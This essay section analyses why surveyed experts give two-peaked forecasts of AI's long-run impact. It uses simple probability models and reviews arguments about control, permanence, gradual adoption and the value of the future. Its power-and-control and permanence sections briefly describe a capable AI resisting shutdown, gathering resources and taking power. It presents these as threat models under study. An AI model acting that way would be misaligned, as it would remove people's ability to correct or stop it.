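The way a questionnaire groups outcomes can create two peaks, but people may also have good reasons to expect extremes. People who expect them usually argue that AI far more capable than humans would have enormous effects, that control over it would determine whether those effects were good or bad, and that the result would be hard or impossible to reverse. Critics dispute each of these claims, and some also think that many middling futures could remain possible even if all three were true.

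### Power and control

*Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) reviews the evidence for three linked claims. The first is that there is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100. The second is that, if they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems keep improving AI. The third is that this explosion could destroy everything we value if nobody controls it, but would benefit humanity enormously if it is controlled. Respondents to the outcome question assume that HLMI exists, so they only have to judge how far AI would go beyond it and whether anyone would be in control.

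Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known reasons to doubt that people would control a very capable system by default. High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so the system needn't share human values. It would also gather resources and try to stay switched on, because both help to achieve most goals (instrumental convergence). It could therefore do great harm while pursuing a trivial aim, without any hostility to people. The same abilities would make a well-directed system very good at curing diseases or producing cheap energy.

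*Charting the precipice*, an essay on existential risk, argues that aligned AI, whose aims match human interests, would most likely deal with all other existential threats and let civilisation spread beyond Earth. Without aligned AI, it argues, unaligned AI or some other disaster would probably kill everyone or permanently limit what humanity can become.

That account leaves almost no room for an ordinary future, but it treats alignment as something an AI either has or lacks. Muehlhauser and Salamon make the weaker claim that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "could" destroy everything. It might instead do moderate damage, and people might have partial control. A simple model shows that a forecast can have two peaks even if partial control is not rare.

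### Size alone can fill both ends

This model is an illustration, not an estimate. Let

outcome = A × c

where A is the size of AI's effect and c is how well it is directed, from −1 (as badly as possible) to 1 (as well as possible). Suppose someone has no idea how well AI will be directed and treats every value of c as equally likely. The outcome is then spread evenly between −A and A. If results between −1 and 1 count as middling, they cover a length of 2 out of a total of 2A. When A is at least 1, their probability is therefore 2/(2A), or 1/A:

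| A | Below −1 (extremely bad) | Between −1 and 1 (middling) | Above 1 (extremely good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% |

At A = 10, this person puts 90% on the top and bottom categories without believing that control is all or nothing. Even slightly good direction, such as c = 0.3, gives an outcome of 3, well into the top category. The distribution of outcomes has no peaks, so the forecast's two peaks again come only from the form's top and bottom categories being open-ended.

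The result still holds if middling direction is more likely than very good or very bad direction. Suppose the probability density of c is highest at 0 and falls linearly to zero at −1 and 1. The chance of a middling outcome is then 2/A − 1/A², which is 75% at A = 2 and 19% at A = 10.

Beliefs about control mostly determine how the probability of an extreme outcome divides between good and bad. If someone thinks people will manage fairly well, so that c is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 1, then A = 10 gives a 27% chance of an extremely bad outcome, 13% of a middling one and 60% of an extremely good one.

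The model relies on the strong assumptions that A is large and that a single value of c applies to all of AI's effects. Critics have good reasons to question both.

### Permanent results

People recover from most disasters, but not from extinction. Some other disasters might be just as permanent. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper by MacAskill and Assadi, gives the examples of a global totalitarian regime that never falls, and an AI that takes power and keeps some humans alive much as people conserve giant pandas. Good outcomes could also last, if aligned AI made civilisation safe from later threats.

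Middling futures become less likely over time, because a civilisation can leave a middling state but not a permanent one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each decade brings a 1% chance of irreversible disaster and a 3% chance of a safe and lasting good future. The chance that neither has happened after n decades is 0.96ⁿ, which is 66% after a century, 13% after five centuries and less than 2% after a thousand years. The eventual chance of disaster is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, and that of the good future is 75%.

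This matters for the outcome question because its wording refers to the "long-run" impact of HLMI but doesn't specify a period. Two people who agree completely about the yearly risks would give very different profiles if one thought about the year 2100 and the other about the year 3000.

AI could also make human choices permanent. Forethought describes how an AGI assigned to enforce a constitution could do so indefinitely. Human officials die, change their minds or lose power, but digital agents can copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places, and check their current goals against the original version. The division of space could last just as long. Stars are so far apart that attackers would find it hard to hit their targets, so the first group to settle a star system might be able to keep it forever, even against a much stronger enemy.

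Early choices could matter even if they look temporary. A dictator might secure power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and reach AGI before those twenty years end. MacAskill and Assadi think some arrangement is at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct.

But permanent arrangements can also be mediocre. If the example also includes a 2% chance per decade that the world settles into a mediocre one, such as a stable government that keeps everyone fed and forbids most dissent, a third of all futures eventually end there (2 out of 1 + 3 + 2) and stay there. So permanence supports a forecast with little in the middle only if lasting mediocrity is unlikely. MacAskill and Assadi use permanence to argue for the opposite conclusion, that people can improve the far future in many ways besides preventing a catastrophe.

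A reader of *Against Maxipok*, the paper's shorter version on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that AGI would make anything permanent. An AGI with fixed values would still collect evidence, which could change how it pursued those values and perhaps even the meaning of the concepts they depend on. It might also behave randomly at times, and over a very long period a random act could end the arrangement it was enforcing. These doubts apply to dictatorships, constitutions and utopias, but not to extinction. If the reader is right, extremely bad outcomes are more likely to be permanent than extremely good ones.

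### Gradual change with correction along the way

The best-known case against extreme forecasts is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades in which people adapted and kept control. They reject both utopian and dystopian forecasts because these treat AI as a kind of separate species instead of a tool.

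Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. Fast progress in methods doesn't remove the delays in the later stages. Electricity did little for productivity for almost 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because the big gains came only once factories had changed their layouts, hiring and training. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

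Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. A review of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether someone will commit another crime, found mostly simple statistical methods that are decades old. One more complex tool, the health software company Epic's system for detecting sepsis, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which doctors would do only after suspecting an infection.

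Delays like these give people time to correct mistakes. After the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs that can halt trading. In the model, AI's effect then arrives in instalments, each with its own c. If there are ten instalments of size 1, each as likely to be badly directed as well directed, the total is middling about 41% of the time. If a single c applies to an effect of size 10, the total is middling 10% of the time.

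If people also learned enough to keep every instalment at or above zero, the total would almost certainly pass 1 and count as extremely good. So gradual change doesn't by itself make middling outcomes likely. People who expect AI to have a very large effect, and expect successful correction, should be optimistic. Neutrality makes more sense for those who think the total effect will be small or that the benefits and harms will cancel out.

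In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) divide their case into an economic part and a safety part. They think slow adoption will spread AI's economic effects over time, and that people can keep AI under control even if its aims don't match their own. The two parts rest on different arguments, so a person could accept either one without the other. Someone who thinks AI will transform the world quickly but stay under control should put most of their probability on an extremely good outcome.

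The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman, disagrees with both parts. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive users set the pace, not the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to buy an official sepsis tool, but their doctors can start asking a chatbot for advice the same day. The group considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important users. AI companies are lightly regulated and very good at using AI, so they could use it to speed up their own research, then use the much more capable resulting systems to get around other people's delays.

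The two sides disagree even about how quickly people have adopted AI so far. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey by the American Medical Association in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. These figures probably measure different uses, since a doctor could ask about drug doses every day and never ask for a diagnosis. Both are also about two years old, so they are little evidence of how quickly people are adopting AI today.

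Gradual change can also be very fast. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI research to increase gradually, and the AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but it compares its forecast to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply published on LessWrong, similarly argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't mean AI will continue to resemble earlier technologies.

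These replies are persuasive against the idea that gradual progress guarantees time for correction, but weaker against the claim that the main limits on AI lie outside the systems themselves. A better AI can't make a five-year drug trial finish in a week, although it might make some trials unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly.

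They also describe their forecast as the median outcome and give no probabilities, so it is compatible with a substantial chance of catastrophe or of something far better than they describe. They decline to predict what will happen after the period they cover, whereas the outcome question is about the long run. A respondent could accept the essay's whole account of the next few decades and still give a two-peaked answer about the next thousand years.

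### Futures that are good for some and bad for others

Even a permanent and enormous effect could be good for some people and bad for others. Narayanan and Kapoor consider inequality a likely harm of AI. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which groups with different values each control part of space, and individuals spend some of their wealth well and some of it badly. Such a future could fall anywhere between the worst and best extremes, depending on how much each group controls.

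In the model, a middling total becomes more likely when AI's effect is divided equally among more groups, each with its own independent c. With N groups, the standard deviation of the total is A/√(3N), so it shrinks as N grows. If A is 10, the chance of a middling total is 10% for one group, 19% for two, about 41% for ten and 92% for a hundred. If A is 100, the chance is only about 14% even with a hundred groups, because a larger effect takes many more groups to average out.

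The weak point of this argument is its assumption that countries' outcomes are independent. If every country depends on similar AI systems with the same flaw, or if one system takes control everywhere, a single c applies to the whole world no matter how many governments there are. The disagreement about mixed futures is therefore largely about whether power over AI will be spread out or concentrated.

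People must also decide how to report a mixed future on the form. In one such future, nine billion people live far better than anyone does today, while AI helps a dictator keep another billion in misery. Three respondents who all expect this future could give different answers. One might weigh the two groups' lives and choose "on balance good". Another might choose "extremely bad" because they don't think other people's happiness can make up for such suffering. A third might split the probability between the two ends of the scale.

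### Is the future's value all or nothing?

Philosophers have had a related argument about how valuable the future could be. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule does not distinguish between better and worse OK outcomes. MacAskill and Assadi think it would be right if a claim they call Dichotomy were true. Dichotomy is the claim that, whatever we do, the difference humanity makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be either close to zero or close to some very high value.

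MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for Dichotomy and reject them all. One is that any fairly good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. People can spend only so much on their own comfort, so in a very rich future even a weak wish to do good might guide most spending. They reply that people may be wrong about what is good, and might fill the galaxy with temples to their god. A dictator could also learn what is right and not care. One reader of *Against Maxipok* argued that people who want to do whatever is right should come to agree as they share evidence. But the reader accepted that this doesn't work for people attached to particular causes, such as one person who wants to help cows and another who wants to help chickens.

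Another argument is that value has a ceiling. A world of a hundred billion free and very happy people might be nearly as good as any future could be, so most futures that avoided disaster would be close to the ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi object that badness seems to have no such limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Bad futures would then spread over a very wide range instead of clustering.

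The remaining argument is that the best use of resources may be a thousand times better than nearly any other likely use, so a society that missed it would achieve almost no value by comparison. The evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated the most intense experience of their lives at least twice as intense as the second most intense. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work similarly. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided on the claim, but they point out that even then, the total value could fall anywhere between the two extremes if some groups found the best use and others didn't.

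They also argue that uncertainty counts against Dichotomy. If someone thinks the future's value might be all or nothing but might also vary smoothly, averaging the two forecasts still puts plenty of probability on outcomes in the middle.

The dispute has practical consequences. Suppose a strong world government would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but permanently make the future 5% worse. If surviving without that government is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without it and 0.95 with it. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because only the lower risk counts. The introductory essay *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* multiplies the chance of survival by the value of the future if we survive. If the chance of survival were 80% and the future were worth 10% of the best possible, making survival certain would raise the product from 8% to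 10%, while doubling the value of the future would raise it to 16%.

One reader defended a weaker form of Dichotomy. Most permanent arrangements that lead away from the best futures may destroy more than 90% of the available value, which would make them existential catastrophes too. Exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a good civilisation and a bad one, would not make this general picture useless. The weaker form is a reasonable alternative to the strict one, which a few plausible middling futures are enough to refute. But it needs an argument that most mediocre arrangements are that bad.

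Another reader drew the opposite conclusion from the point about divided resources. If very many groups share the universe, their differences will average out, and nearly all futures in which humanity survives will have a similar total value. The value of the future would again depend mainly on whether humanity survives long enough to reach that stage. But this view needn't produce peaks at both extremes of the outcome question. If the average civilisation were only moderately good, the peaks would be at "on balance good" and "extremely bad".

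Survey respondents can mostly avoid this dispute, because the outcome question uses a much coarser scale. MacAskill and Assadi compare futures with the best humanity could achieve with about 10²² star systems. A peaceful, happy and very rich civilisation that never left the solar system might achieve a tiny fraction of that, but most people would still call it "extremely good". Someone who thinks values of 1%, 20% and 60% of the maximum are equally likely rejects Dichotomy, yet could put all three in the top category. So even if MacAskill and Assadi are right, experts could reasonably give two-peaked answers to the survey.

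### Predictions about survey answers

These views lead to different profiles:

| What a person expects | What their profile should look like |
|---|---|
| Enormous effects, with control uncertain | Peaks at both extremes |
| Enormous effects, with control likely | Main peak at "extremely good" |
| Limited effects | Peak at "more or less neutral" |
| Large effects spread over decades, with mistakes corrected | One peak on the good side |
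| Permanent but mediocre arrangements | More weight on "on balance good" and "on balance bad" |

The 2011 correlation of 0.8 between later dates and neutral outcomes fits this pattern if people who expected machine intelligence later also expected it to have smaller effects. The questionnaire had no question about the size of those effects, so this explanation is a guess.

The ESPAI data allow a better test. If the size of AI's effects explains the two peaks, respondents who think AI will probably become vastly better than humans soon after HLMI should assign more total probability to the two extremes. How they divide it between good and bad should depend on their views about control. If the total were unrelated to whether respondents expect such rapid improvement, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

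People can also give two-peaked answers because they are unsure which view is right. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that their essay and *AI 2027* rest on such different accounts of how technology changes society that blending them may produce nonsense. They think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. Someone undecided between the two views should therefore average their forecasts rather than imagine a compromise future. Suppose this person's profile would be 10/45/25/15/5 if AI is a normal technology and 45/5/0/5/45 if it isn't. If they think both equally likely, their overall profile is 27.5/25/12.5/10/25.

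That is very close to the average profile of the AGI conference attendees in 2012, which was 28/25/12/12/24. The example shows that a person's forecast can have two clear peaks even if they think there is an even chance that AI will turn out to be fairly ordinary. Almost half the probability, 47.5%, is still in the three middle categories. The match doesn't show how the attendees reasoned, because it's easy to invent two profiles that produce such a match.

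### Reasons that respondents gave

Few of the polls asked people to explain their answers to the outcome question. The 2011 form had space for five probabilities but not for reasons. Sandberg and Bostrom, who ran that poll, summarise the result as "AGI poses extreme benefits and risks", but this is their wording, not the participants'. They report only one participant's reason, which was that great benefits might come with an extraordinary need for control. This fits the argument about power and control, but it also describes a mixed future, and the possibility of such a future is one of the objections to two-peaked forecasts.

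Most AGI-09 participants thought the danger depended on who built AGI first, which supports the idea that direction matters. But they meant different things by "control". Some feared the machine itself and others feared its owners, so an obedient AI would reassure only the first group.

Later studies collected fuller reasons, but only for people's estimates of the chance of a catastrophe. The explanations from the 2023 adversarial collaboration and LEAP's 2026 round fit the arguments about speed and correction fairly well, since people in both studies disagreed about how well society would respond. These explanations don't show whether the same people also expected enormous benefits, or why anyone would consider a neutral outcome unlikely.
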